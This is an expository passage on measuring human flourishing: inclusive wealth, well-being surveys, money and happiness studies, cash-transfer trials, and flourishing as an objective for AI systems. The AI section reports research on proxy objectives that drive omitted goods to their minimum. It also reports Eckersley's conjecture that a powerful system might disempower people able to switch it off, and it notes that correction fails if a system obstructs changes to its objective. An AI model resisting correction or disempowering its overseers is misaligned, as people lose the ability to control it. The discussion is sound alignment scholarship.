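To see where a price of 3 could come from, suppose a unit of produced capital adds 1 to well-being, all at once. A unit of standing forest adds 0.06 every year for ever, starting next year, by preventing floods and giving people somewhere to walk. At a pure time preference of 2 per cent, the forest's benefits are worth 0.06 ÷ 0.02 = 3. The table keeps the physical changes the same and varies only the ethical assumptions.

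| Assumption | Shadow price of forest | Change in inclusive wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Count all future years at 2% | 3 | −2 |
| Count all future years at 1% | 6 | −14 |
| Count all future years at 3% | 2 | +2 |
| Count only the next thirty years, at 2% | 1.34 | +4.6 |
| Count all future years at 2%, on a theory of well-being that halves the good a forest does | 1.5 | +4 |

A hedonist might accept the last row if people get little pleasure from the forest, but someone who agrees with Nussbaum that living with animals and nature is good in itself would choose a higher price. If the floods mainly hit people who are already badly off, a supporter of the priority view would also raise the forest's price, because they give those people's losses extra weight.

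The value assigned to an additional person depends on population ethics. On the total view, someone with a good life adds to V through her own well-being as well as through what she does for others. On a critical-level view, the same person may reduce V. Accountants who divide inclusive wealth by the number of people are taking a position in this dispute, though they may not realize it.

So inclusive wealth can't help anyone decide what flourishing is, whose flourishing counts or how much weight the future gets, because its prices can't be calculated until those questions are answered. Once they are, it can show whether a community is leaving its successors enough to do as well, which no figure for income can show. Someone who agrees with Velleman that a life is more than the sum of its years will reject the formula for V, but the theorem about prices holds for any V that depends smoothly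 on the assets. That person would find it hard to say how the stories of people's lives depend on the amount of forest.

Even with perfect prices, rising inclusive wealth doesn't mean that people are living well. If a dictator made everyone work sixteen hours a day and invested the proceeds well, inclusive wealth could rise every year while the people were miserable. Rising inclusive wealth means that the well-being the country can expect from then on is increasing, but it may be increasing from a very low level.

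### Finding the prices

To find the shadow price of a forest, an economist has to predict how people's lives would go over many decades with slightly more forest and with slightly less, and then judge how much better one future is. In practice, statisticians use market prices where they exist and estimates elsewhere. They often value education by the extra wages it brings, so a nurse's training counts for less than a banker's if the nurse earns less. The valuation then depends again on market prices, which the theory was meant to replace.

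The results can depend heavily on a single estimate. When Arrow, Dasgupta and three colleagues calculated the wealth of five countries in 2012, they valued people's health at far more than all other assets combined. A modest change in the value they gave to an extra year of life could therefore outweigh any change in factories or forests.

The same problem affects estimates for the whole world. Dasgupta's 2021 review for the British Treasury reported that between 1992 and 2014, produced capital per person doubled and human capital per person rose by about 13 per cent, while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40 per cent. Whether people became better off depends on what the lost nature was worth compared with the new roads and machines.

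The UN expert group warns of a "sustainability mirage", in which growth in other kinds of capital hides the destruction of nature, so it wants separate indicators of environmental limits. With the true shadow prices, inclusive wealth would fall as forests were destroyed, because a forest that no machine could replace would have a very high price. But a price estimated when forests were plentiful will be too low when few are left, and near a point of collapse the assumption that V changes smoothly fails. It seems sensible to keep the separate indicators, at least until the estimates are much better.

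Trust and good institutions are harder still. The group counts them as capital, but measures them by the shares of people who say that most people can be trusted and who have confidence in the civil service. These measures are useful, but it isn't clear what one more unit of trust would be. Trust could instead be treated as part of the forecast, since it affects how much good the other assets do. If a country's courts became corrupt, its inclusive wealth would then fall because its factories and schools were worth less, but only if somebody revised the prices of those assets.

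The group does not consider the method ready for use. It asks statisticians, the World Bank and the UN Environment Programme to agree on guidelines for measuring wealth, to explore estimating shadow prices for environmental assets, and to plan for countries to adopt the guidelines over five to ten years.

Better prices would help the people of the valley make small decisions, such as whether to fell one row of trees to pay for a new pump. But the mine would replace the whole orchard, and multiplying the price of one tree by the number of trees could give a badly wrong value for the orchard. The last trees left standing might be worth much more than the first ones felled, particularly if they are all that holds the soil on the hillside. To value the mine properly, people would have to compare how everyone's life would go under each plan, and after that they would no longer need the prices.

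## What surveys and experiments show about money and flourishing

Researchers have asked millions of people how their lives are going and compared the answers with their incomes, instead of estimating prices. How much we learn about flourishing this way depends on the questions they asked and on whether people in different countries mean the same thing by the same score.

### Ladders, satisfaction and feelings

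In the 1960s, the American psychologist Hadley Cantril devised one of the best-known survey questions about well-being. People imagine a ladder on which step 10 is the best possible life for them and step 0 the worst, then say which step they are on. The *World Happiness Report* ranks countries by these answers, called life evaluations, and in 2026 it put Finland first for the ninth year in a row. In other surveys, people rate how satisfied they are with their lives from 0 to 10.

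People's answers to Cantril's ladder tend to follow income more closely than their answers about life satisfaction do. The image of a ladder may be part of the reason, since in one study people answering the question thought mainly about money and status. In *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder*, Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) compared both answers with 11 other ratings people gave of their own lives, such as their health, purpose and friendships. Life satisfaction had the higher average correlation with these ratings in all 22 countries. To the researchers' surprise, it was also more strongly correlated with money worries in 14 of the 22.

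Padgett and colleagues conclude that a survey that can ask only one question should ask about satisfaction. That makes sense for someone who already thinks the other 11 ratings cover what matters. But a cheerful person may rate everything highly, so satisfaction could also have tracked the other ratings well because it depends more on mood.

To measure feelings, researchers ask people whether they felt happy or worried for much of yesterday, or message their phones to ask how they feel right now. The answers are closest to what a hedonist wants to know. They leave out how people judge their lives as a whole, and money can affect those judgments differently from feelings.

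### Twelve questions in 22 countries

The Global Flourishing Study covers more of life than either single question does. Its first wave surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries, mostly in 2023 (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Flourishing Study*). Its index averages 12 self-ratings from 0 to 10. Ten cover VanderWeele's five domains, with two for each. The other two ask how often people worry about monthly bills and about safety, food or housing, where 10 means never.

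The study's definition of flourishing covers a person's surroundings as well as the rest of her life. It also includes the phrase "relative attainment", so researchers can say that one imperfect life goes better than another. But the index leaves out surroundings, so someone who is content with her friends and her health gets the same score whether or not her town has honest courts and a clean river. The survey includes questions about trust, belonging and satisfaction with the local area, but the researchers exclude the answers from the index because people disagree more about what makes a good community than about what is good for one person. The index also contains nothing an outsider could check, so Irena, who has learned to want little, might score well.

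| Country | All 12 items | Without the two financial items |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.10 (1st) | 8.47 (1st) |
| Mexico | 7.64 (4th) | 8.19 (2nd) |
| United States | 7.11 (12th) | 7.18 (15th) |
| Sweden | 7.10 (13th) | 7.04 (18th) |
| India | 6.87 (19th) | 7.43 (12th) |
| Japan | 5.89 (22nd) | 5.93 (22nd) |

Averaging the items gives financial security a sixth of the total weight, which is no easier to justify than any other share. The two columns imply that Swedes averaged about 7.4 on the financial items, Indonesians about 6.3 and Indians about 4.1. Sweden would overtake Indonesia only if financial security made up more than about 55 per cent of the index, so Indonesia's lead doesn't depend much on the weights. But Sweden overtakes India at little more than 10 per cent, so the order of those two countries depends almost entirely on the weights.

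The study returns to the same people each year. VanderWeele discussed the latest results in the Harvard Gazette's *The things that money can’t buy*. As in the first wave, Indonesia, the Philippines, Israel, Mexico and Poland were the top five, and Japan and Turkey were at the bottom. People in richer countries still tended to report more financial security and higher life evaluations, but weaker relationships, less meaning and less concern for others. Hope, gratitude, good relationships and the freedom to pursue what matters had positive effects around the world, which VanderWeele said were largest in the more developed countries.

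Many people dropped out after the first wave, so it is hard to know how far to trust the later ones. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62 per cent of first-wave participants took part in the second, including 84 per cent in the United States but only 38 per cent in Indonesia. *Panel Attrition, Data Imputation and Age Patterns in Subjective Ill-being* finds that young people left most often. The researchers give more weight to the kinds of people who tended to leave, but this works only if those who stayed resemble those who left in ways the survey recorded.

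### More meaning within countries, less between them

Within countries, financially secure people tend to find more meaning in life, but people in countries with a higher GDP per person tend to report less of it. VanderWeele told the Harvard Gazette that this relationship between meaning and money was "a bit shocking." These invented figures for three people in each of two countries show how both patterns can be true.

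| | Financial security | Average | Sense of meaning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer country | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 8.0, 8.4, 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Richer country | 5, 7, 9 | 7 | 7.0, 7.4, 7.8 | 7.4 |

In each country, someone whose financial security is 2 points higher finds 0.4 points more meaning in life. Yet the richer country averages 1 point less meaning, because a person there finds 1.4 points less than an equally secure person in the poorer country. Something besides people's own finances must account for that 1.4-point difference. The country averages therefore don't show that a poor family would find life less meaningful if it got more money.

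Religion is one possible explanation for why people in poorer countries report more meaning in life. Across the 22 countries, people who attend services more than once a week averaged 7.67 on the whole index, compared with 6.86 for people who never attend. In 2014 the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found the same pattern of meaning and national wealth across 132 countries, and religion seemed to account for much of it. VanderWeele also suggests that people find meaning in providing for one another and lose some of it when they spend more time pursuing money.

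Either explanation could be right, but countries differ in so many ways that comparing 22 of them can't show which one is. VanderWeele and colleagues ask how a country can have both a high GDP and plenty of meaning, and they say they are not claiming that a higher GDP reduces meaning. Their results don't show that having both is impossible, and they aren't a reason for a poor country to stay poor.

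### A survey that New Zealand wins

Country rankings vary with the index used. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* (Shiba, Cowden and colleagues, 2022) used about 1.2 million interviews from 162 countries between 2009 and 2019. The interviews covered the same five domains but had no item on finances, and New Zealand, Ireland and Australia ranked highest. Indonesia was tenth, with the same rounded score as the United States (7.50), but it scored a full point higher than the United States in the later Global Flourishing Study. Egypt ranked 148th, although its average in the Global Flourishing Study was also higher than that of the United States.

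Shiba and colleagues used no financial items, so such items can't explain why rich countries came out ahead. Their other questions also differed from those in the Global Flourishing Study, which measures character partly by asking people whether they always act to promote good, even in difficult situations. The earlier survey asked whether they had given to charity, volunteered or helped a stranger in the past month. Answers about conduct are harder to inflate, but giving to charity is easier for people with money to spare. On health, the earlier survey asked about pain and rest the previous day, while the later study asks for a general rating.

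The choice between a whole index and a single question matters even more for some countries. Indonesia was tenth on the index but 89th on the ladder, while Denmark was first on the ladder and 13th on the index. Across all the countries, though, the two measures had a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match, and South Sudan came last on both. The choice of measure matters most for countries near the top and in the middle, and a government could choose the one that ranks its country higher.

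### Whether an 8 means the same everywhere

Some of these differences may reflect how people answer rather than how they live. A translation can make a question sound stronger or weaker, and people in some cultures may avoid the ends of a scale or think it boastful to claim a high score. VanderWeele and colleagues therefore warn against reading their country averages as rankings. A preference for the middle of a scale can't fully explain Japan's low scores, as people often suggest it does, because Japan also does badly on yes-or-no questions. But modesty could affect those answers too.

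Blanchflower, Bryson and Cui found in *An Evaluation of Biases in Wellbeing Estimates Using Interviewers Versus Online Data* that participants in the Global Flourishing Study gave higher answers on average by telephone than online, perhaps because it is harder to tell a stranger that your life is going badly. The study used only online questionnaires in seven of the most advanced countries, but both methods in 15 countries, by Blanchflower and colleagues' count. Part of the gap between rich and middle-income countries may therefore come from how the researchers collected the answers. VanderWeele's Human Flourishing Program accepts this as a reasonable concern.

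The items in the index are also more closely correlated in some places than in others. *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* (Zambelli, Tse and colleagues, 2025) reports an average correlation between the 12 items of 0.67 in Hong Kong and 0.22 in Egypt. Two Egyptians with the same total score can therefore have very different lives. The total describes a person's answers much better in Hong Kong, though perhaps partly because some people there gave nearly the same answer to every question.

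Answers to well-being surveys are hard to average because, even for one person, the step from 3 to 4 may not represent the same gain as the step from 7 to 8. Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while in another half answer 3 and half answer 8. The first town has the higher average answer, 6 against 5.5. But if well-being rises with the square of the answer, the second town has the higher average well-being, 36.5 against 36. In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that many well-known findings about happiness could reverse in this way.

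In 2022 Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald followed about 700,000 people in Britain, Germany and Australia and found that those who gave lower satisfaction scores were more likely to leave their jobs, partners or homes afterwards. The probability changed by similar amounts from one step of the scale to the next, which suggests that people space the steps fairly evenly. This gives some reason to trust comparisons between people in the same country, which most of the research on income relies on, but it doesn't prove that an 8 means the same in Indonesia as in Sweden.

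### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the American economist Richard Easterlin reported that rich Americans were happier than poor ones at any one time, but that Americans as a whole had become no happier since the 1940s, although their incomes had risen a great deal. He suggested that people judge their incomes by what others have. If so, a person becomes happier when her own income rises, but not when everyone else's rises with it.

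Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in rich countries were more satisfied than people in poor ones, and that satisfaction rose with income about as steeply between countries as within them. Japan had been the most striking example of economic growth without greater satisfaction. They showed that the questions in the Japanese survey had changed over the years, and that satisfaction had usually risen with income during periods when the wording stayed the same.

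Easterlin replied that his paradox concerned trends over ten years or more. Happiness falls in recessions and rises in recoveries, so it follows income over short periods even if it goes nowhere in the long run. His best case was China, where average consumption roughly quadrupled between 1990 and 2010. Satisfaction fell at first and then partly recovered, without the large increase that his critics' figures implied. But many Chinese workers lost secure jobs and the benefits that came with them in those years, so the trend could reflect those losses even if growth itself made people happier.

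The dispute has lasted partly because growth is slow. Suppose each doubling of income raises average satisfaction by half a point out of 10. Ten years of growth at 2 per cent would then raise it by only about 0.14 points, which a change in wording or a bad year could easily hide. The effect should be easier to see over a longer period. American income per person roughly tripled between 1946 and 2014, which should have added about 0.8 points on the same assumption, but reported happiness stayed flat. This may be partly because much of the growth went to people who were already rich. Easterlin seems to be right about the United States, but comparisons between countries suggest that growth often does make people happier.

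A 2024 study by Eric Galbraith and colleagues makes the link between life satisfaction and national income look less strict. They interviewed 2,966 people in 19 small-scale societies around the world, mostly Indigenous or local communities living largely from the land. Only about two thirds of households had any cash income, and most of the communities had an estimated income below $1,000 per person a year. The average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, and in four communities it was above 8, as high as in the richest countries. The lowest community average was 5.1.

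Global polls usually miss such communities, and this study shows that people can report very satisfying lives with hardly any money, though not that they have no use for it. Cash income understates what people have when they grow their own food and build their own houses, so someone in a city with $1,000 a year and no land would be far worse off than they are. Satisfied people may still lose children to illnesses that a clinic could treat, and those deaths count for more under a theory that treats health as a good in itself than they do in a satisfaction score.

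### Is there an income beyond which more doesn't help?

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton published a famous study of money and happiness, based on over 450,000 survey answers from Americans. People's ratings of their lives kept rising with income, but their feelings on the previous day stopped improving, on average, at a household income of about $75,000 a year. Newspapers reported that money stops buying happiness at that point, which ignored the result for life ratings.

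The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau in 2021. He analyzed about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans, whose phones prompted them at various moments to rate how they felt, from very bad to very good. Average feelings improved by about the same amount each time income doubled, above $80,000 as well as below.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party, and published the result in 2023. They concluded that the 2010 questions mostly measured unhappiness, because they could hardly distinguish happy people from very happy ones. Someone who already says yes when asked whether she felt happy yesterday can't give a better answer if she becomes happier. In Killingsworth's data, the plateau appeared only among the least happy fifth of people, whose feelings improved with income up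 to about $100,000 and hardly at all beyond it. For most people, happiness kept rising steadily with income, and for the happiest it rose even faster above $100,000. The researchers suggested that the least happy people at high incomes suffer from miseries that money does little to relieve, such as heartbreak, bereavement or depression.

Happiness rose steadily with income, but the increase was small. The typical person in a household earning $250,000 a year was only about five points happier on a 100-point scale than the typical person in one earning $15,000. According to the same paper, a fourfold difference in income had about the same effect on how people felt as a weekend did, and less than a third of the effect of a headache.

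The economist Mikkel Bennedsen, however, reanalysed the data in 2024 and found evidence of a plateau at about $200,000. In the same year, Killingsworth compared other surveys and reported that people with fortunes in the millions were much more satisfied with life than those earning over $500,000. But his wealthy participants came from separate samples, and they were asked about satisfaction, which may respond to money more than feelings do. Few people in ordinary surveys are that rich, so claims about the richest people are based on little data.

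None of these studies shows how much of the pattern money causes. Cheerfulness may help people earn more, and illness can make someone both poor and unhappy. Following people over time helps a little. *Longitudinal Analyses in the Global Flourishing Study* reports that people who felt financially secure in the first wave tended to score higher on flourishing a year later, even after adjusting for many other differences. But feeling secure depends on temperament as well as money. A better test is to give money to some people at random and see whether their lives improve.

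### Cash for people in poor countries

In 2022, Joel McGuire, Caspar Kaiser and Anders Bach-Mortensen combined 45 studies of cash transfers in low- and middle-income countries. The studies covered about 117,000 people and compared recipients with similar people who received no money. After two years on average, recipients did better by 0.13 standard deviations on questions about happiness or satisfaction and by 0.07 on measures of mental health, such as depression. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If one standard deviation is 2 points on a 10-point scale, 0.13 is about a quarter of a point, enough to move a typical person past about one in twenty of her neighbours.

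Larger transfers did more good, as we should expect if the money caused the improvement. The benefits seemed to shrink slowly, though few studies followed people for many years. Many of the transfers were small, so a gain of a quarter of a point is more meaningful than it sounds. A question about happiness may also miss other benefits that money brings to someone who is hungry.

A trial in Kenya shows how much the choice of survey question can matter. Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro studied households that received grants from the charity GiveDirectly, typically worth at least several months of spending. About nine months later, the recipients were happier and more satisfied than a comparison group. But life satisfaction fell among villagers whose neighbours had become richer, as Easterlin's explanation would predict, while their happiness and stress didn't measurably change. Apparently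 they thought less of their lives without feeling any worse, so a hedonist and a satisfaction theorist could disagree about whether the grants had harmed them.

A later trial makes that harm look less likely to be general. Dennis Egger and colleagues studied grants of about $1,000 to over 10,000 Kenyan households across 653 villages. Recipients spent much of the money locally, so people who got no grant also spent more. The researchers found no clear sign that non-recipients' psychological well-being had suffered. People may mind less that their neighbours are richer when some of the money reaches them too.

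### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

The research organisation OpenResearch ran one of the largest American trials. It recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes in Texas and Illinois and randomly chose 1,000 to receive $1,000 a month for three years, starting in late 2020. The other 2,000 received $50 a month. Average household income was about $30,000, so the larger payments raised it by roughly 40 per cent.

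In the first year, recipients reported less stress and mental distress than the comparison group and had less trouble affording food. By the second year these differences had largely gone, and the economist Sarah Miller and her colleagues could rule out even quite small improvements in mental health. They also found no improvement in physical health in either questionnaires or blood tests, though recipients spent somewhat more on medical care. The benefits faded while the payments were still arriving, so the end of the payments can't explain the change.

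Perhaps people got used to the extra income, or their spending rose until they felt as stretched as before. The trial also took place during the pandemic and a period of high inflation. Both groups lived through these conditions, so they can't explain the difference between the groups, but the results might be different in calmer years. In another American trial, Baby's First Years, poor mothers who received $333 a month were no less depressed or anxious than those who received $20.

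These measures don't cover everything that matters in a life. OpenResearch's recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group and spent much of that time on leisure. An economist might count the lost earnings as a cost. Someone who agrees with Sen would say that being able to afford a free afternoon is a gain in freedom, even if it doesn't lower distress scores.

One experiment suggests that money can make people happier in richer countries as well as poorer ones. In 2022 Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn reported that 200 people in seven countries had each received $10,000 to spend within three months. They became happier than a comparison group who received nothing, and the gains were about three times as large in the poorer countries as in the richer ones. The participants had responded to an advertisement on Twitter, so they weren't typical of their countries, and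 the researchers followed them for only six months.

A study of Swedish lottery players by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini covers a much longer period. It compared people who had won different amounts by chance between five and 22 years earlier. Those who had won more were more satisfied with their lives, with no sign that the effect was wearing off. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Perhaps a lasting fortune changes what people think of their lives more than how they feel, which would fit what Kahneman and Deaton first found about income. A fortune that a person can keep also differs from a monthly payment that will stop after three years.

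The case for giving money to very poor people is therefore much stronger than the case for raising everyone's income in a rich country, at least if the aim is to improve how people rate their lives. No experiment has tested whether a country's economic growth reduces meaning or friendship, because researchers can't randomly assign growth to countries.

The people of the valley can also check their figures against the income research. In the 2023 reanalysis, happiness differed by five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, or about 1.2 points for each doubling of income. If the valley's incomes are in dollars and money explains the whole difference, Ana would be about 1.5 points happier with the mine, which raises her income from 70,000 to 160,000. Ben would be about one point less happy, because his income falls from 70,000 to 40,000. The table gave her a gain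 of 30 and him a loss of 20. A hedonist who still believes those scores has to attribute most of the gain and loss to something other than income, such as the mine's effects on their work, their health or the people around them.

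## Flourishing as an objective for AI systems

The Global Flourishing Study's index omits some things that people value, but this does little harm while researchers only use it to describe how people are doing. These omissions would matter much more if a company built an AI system to raise the score. An AI system's objective is the quantity or standard that its developers build or train it to advance. Developers can rarely measure what they want, so they often use a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in. Income, hours spent on an app and survey answers could all serve as proxies for flourishing.

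### What happens to whatever is left out

Suppose a town divides 100 units of effort between money, m, and relationships, r, and its people's flourishing is

F = √m + √r

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of either good adds less than the one before. The developers of an AI system can measure money but not relationships, so they have the system maximise m, starting from 36.

| Money | Relationships | Flourishing |
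|---|---|---|
| 36 | 64 | 14 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 64 | 36 | 14 |
| 91 | 9 | 12.5 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

At first the system makes people's lives slightly better, so a trial that ended at m = 50 would look like a success. At m = 64 they have far more money than when they started, but their lives are no better. After that their lives get worse faster and faster, and moving the last unit out of relationships accounts for almost a quarter of the fall from the peak.

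Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that something similar happens much more generally. In their model, people want more of several features of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs, and the system's objective includes only some of the features. If the system ever settles on a final arrangement, every feature missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible level. For example, a system whose objective includes money but not relationships would not settle while relationships were above their minimum, because it could still take a little more from them to increase money.

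They point out that the final arrangement need not be bad. If flourishing were m + r, it would be 100 however the system divided the units, and leaving out relationships would do no harm. Omissions do harm when one good can't fully replace another, and most people who accept a list of goods believe that it can't. A hedonist has only pleasure on her list, but a proxy for pleasure, such as time spent watching videos, can still miss most of it.

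Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found conditions under which the loss has no limit. Any change to the world must become impossible or bad if taken far enough, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall low enough. The town doesn't meet the second condition, because relationships stop at zero and flourishing never drops below 10. But relationships can be worse than absent. Suppose r goes below zero as people come to hate one another, each unit below zero takes away half a point of flourishing, and the system can still turn each unit into money. At r = −44 the town has 144 units of money, and flourishing is 12 − 22 = −10. At r = −300 it has 400 units, and flourishing is 20 − 150 = −130. Flourishing keeps falling because each further unit of hatred does the same harm, while the extra money does less and less good.

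Real systems don't optimise this thoroughly, and money and friendship sometimes support each other, so we can't use the theorem to predict how much harm a particular system will do. But the theorem is a good reason not to treat early improvements as evidence that an incomplete objective is safe.

One remedy is to stop the system from changing anything outside its objective, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the town all 100 units are already in use, so a system that had to keep relationships at 64 could do nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also concede that it is hard to keep a system from affecting the many things that nobody has listed.

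Another remedy is to keep changing the objective. At m = 36, one more unit of money adds about 0.08 to flourishing, and losing the unit of relationships it replaces subtracts only about 0.06. People can therefore aim at money for a while, as long as they stop at m = 50. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this kind of correction works if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't obstruct changes to its objective. If it might waste resources, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off at once. The people in charge need to notice that relationships are declining and recognise that this is bad, but they don't need a formula for flourishing.

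### Ranking every outcome

A developer might instead try to put everything that matters into the objective. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Eckersley argued that this fails too, at least for decisions that affect who will exist and how well they will live. An objective in the strict mathematical sense ranks every possible outcome against every other. Arrhenius's theorem implies that any such ranking of populations violates at least one condition that many people find compelling. Eckersley thought this mattered for autonomous weapons and systems that allocate medical care, as well as for more powerful future AI.

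Training a system on people's judgments doesn't avoid the theorem if the result is still a complete ranking. Those people also accept the conflicting conditions, so their judgments will conflict. Eckersley therefore recommended objectives that leave some comparisons uncertain.

The five populations in the earlier table show how much uncertainty this requires. The conditions imply that each of the first four is at least as good as the next, and that the fifth is better than the first. A system can't be unsure about only one of these five comparisons, because being certain of the other four would rule it out. It could give each comparison a probability of being wrong. At least one of the five is wrong in any consistent ranking, so the probabilities must add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one must be 20 per cent or more.

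A supporter of the total view can reply that one of Arrhenius's conditions is false and that a system should follow the correct ranking. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build in such an answer while people disagree so much. That disagreement is a reason for developers to be cautious even if the total view is correct. His argument is weaker for systems whose decisions don't affect who exists. He suspected that conflicts between goods such as freedom and fairness lead to similar theorems, but mathematicians have studied those conflicts much less.

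Eckersley's suggestions for an uncertain system include asking a person, choosing at random and doing nothing, though he admitted that none is ideal. Doing nothing favours whatever already exists, which in the valley would mean keeping the orchard.

Eckersley also conjectured that a powerful system with an open-ended objective, and no uncertainty about it, would almost always try to disempower anyone who might interfere. He thought a system with an uncertain objective would tolerate people unless they were likely to threaten a wide range of objectives. People who could switch the system off might fall under this exception, because a system that was unsure whether to maximise total or average well-being might calculate that they were an obstacle either way.

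### What counts, and for whom

Three recent proposals would make flourishing central to how people design or judge AI systems. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes that companies and governments measure "Return on Flourishing". *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a test for the language models behind chatbots. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI systems that actively support flourishing as well as avoiding harm. Its co-authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

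Ruan and colleagues divide flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Hilliard and colleagues' benchmark uses VanderWeele's five domains and adds financial stability and faith. They added faith partly because research by the Barna Group, which studies religion, found that people with a connection to a church tend to do better in other parts of life. That is evidence that faith leads to flourishing, not that faith is part of it. They also cite VanderWeele's point about communion with God, which is a better reason to include faith but doesn't help in advising someone who isn't religious.

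Neither list includes directing one's own life as a separate item. A system that kindly managed all of Irena's affairs might score well on every item. If her control over her life prevented a higher score, that control would be at risk for the same reason as relationships in the town.

The measures can also be misleading. Ruan and colleagues want figures that organisations can track quickly, because surveys are slow and expensive. They warn that sickness absence can rise either because more people are ill or because more of them can get help. The same caution applies to the divorce rate, which they suggest as one sign of how relationships are going. If a system lowered the rate by making it harder to leave a violent husband, the change could be mistaken for an improvement in people's marriages.

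The benchmark contains 1,229 questions. Some have set answers and come from sources such as exams in anatomy, philosophy and personal finance. Others ask for advice, and language models acting as experts judge whether the reply supports flourishing. Researchers can run the test cheaply on many models, but it measures the quality of the answers, not what happens to people who follow them. GPT-4o mini was one of the judges. When Hilliard and colleagues tested it, it got only 6 per cent of the moral questions with set answers right, but its free-text advice on character scored 85, so at least one of these scores must be a poor measure of good character.

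The proposals also differ about whose flourishing counts and over what time. The benchmark concerns the person asking for advice. It leaves out effects on jobs and the environment, and it evaluates single replies, so it can't detect whether someone has stopped seeing friends after a year of talking to a chatbot. Ruan and colleagues add up flourishing across a population and compare one period with the next. Their formula has no weight for later well-being, but their planetary dimension covers the conditions that future generations of human and non-human life will need. Laukkonen and colleagues would let users and communities decide what flourishing means for them. People not yet born would have no say, though the aim of also supporting ecological flourishing might protect some of their interests.

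### Weights, averages and safeguards

Ruan and colleagues write Fᵢ for the flourishing of person i, which depends on all six dimensions. For a population of n people they give

F = ω₁F₁ + ω₂F₂ + … + ωₙFₙ

where each ω is the weight of one person. They then present what they call the expanded form:

F = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW

Here the letters stand for the six dimensions, from physical (PW) to planetary (PLW), and the weights add up to 1. The symbol ω now refers to the weight of a dimension, and the formula no longer has terms for individual people.

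This difference in notation can change how the formula ranks groups of people. Suppose a village has two people, one scoring 9 on every dimension and the other scoring 1, while both people in a second village score 5. If PW and the rest are averages, every dimension averages 5 in both villages, so the expanded form ranks them equally whatever the weights. If the original formula gives the worse-off person two thirds of the weight, the unequal village scores about 3.7 and the equal one scores 5. A complete formula would need one set of weights for people and another for dimensions.

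The formula also doesn't settle the dispute about population size, because it doesn't fix the sum of the personal weights. If each person has a weight of 1, F is the total and the mine scores higher, 200 to 180, but if each has a weight of 1 ÷ n, F is the average and the orchard scores much higher.

Return on Flourishing is the change in F divided by the resources that produced it:

RoF = ΔF ÷ C

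The ratio of flourishing gained to resources used is useful for finding waste but risky as a target. A project that uses 1 unit of resources and raises flourishing by 2 points has a ratio of 2, while one that uses 50 units and raises it by 50 points has a ratio of only 1. Someone who could choose only one project and looked only at the ratio would give up 48 points of flourishing to save 49 units of resources, even if those resources had no better use.

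For AI systems, Ruan and colleagues propose the objective

R = αΠ + βF

where Π is profit, engagement or another conventional target. As AI makes goods abundant, they would have β approach 1, so that flourishing increasingly dominates. But that depends on α as well. If α also stays at 1, and Π is in millions of dollars while F runs from 0 to 10, profit could easily outweigh everything else.

Later in the paper they add safeguards that work quite differently from a weighted sum. They would ordinarily approve or expand a use of AI only if:

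- its return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise
- no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold
- no substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss
- the result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods
- it does at least as well as other feasible designs

They say that Return on Flourishing should not override rights and is not ready to serve as an AI system's reward function, the score the system is trained to raise. In their example, a company's new AI tools raise output by 15 per cent and reduce errors by 12 per cent, but workers lose autonomy, security and meaning. The company would have to redesign the tools before expanding their use.

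The safeguards are a better guide than the formula, because they stop a large gain in one dimension from hiding a serious loss in another. But somebody must still decide which losses are unacceptable, and the safeguards may favour the way things are. The valley already has its orchard, so the mine would impose a loss of 20 on Ben, while keeping the orchard would only deny Ana a gain of 30. If a loss of 20 is unacceptable, the people must reject the mine, however much Ana would gain.

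Hilliard and colleagues use a geometric mean to account for unbalanced results, multiplying the scores and then taking a root. For scores of 90, 90 and 10, the cube root of the product is about 43, while the ordinary average is about 63. They combine three scores this way within each dimension, then combine the seven dimensions. As under the priority view, gains matter most where things are going worst, but the comparison is between dimensions rather than people.

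This gives developers an odd incentive. The best of the 28 models tested, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 overall, with 88 for finance and 43 for faith. Raising its finance score to 100 would bring the total to only about 73, but doubling its faith score would bring it to nearly 80. A developer who wanted a better total would therefore gain more by working on faith, even if most users asked about finance. The geometric mean also penalizes weakness only in the items on the list, so a model can neglect anything else without lowering its total.

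### Letting users decide

Laukkonen and colleagues worry that a system meant to promote flourishing could push everyone towards the same few values while presenting this as benevolence. They warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise. Instead, users could authorise a system to help them live up to their own longer-term goals, or choose one that simply follows instructions. The benchmark is poorly suited to this approach because it gives replies that defer or don't answer the same minimum score as harmful ones. Sometimes the most respectful reply is to leave the decision to the user.

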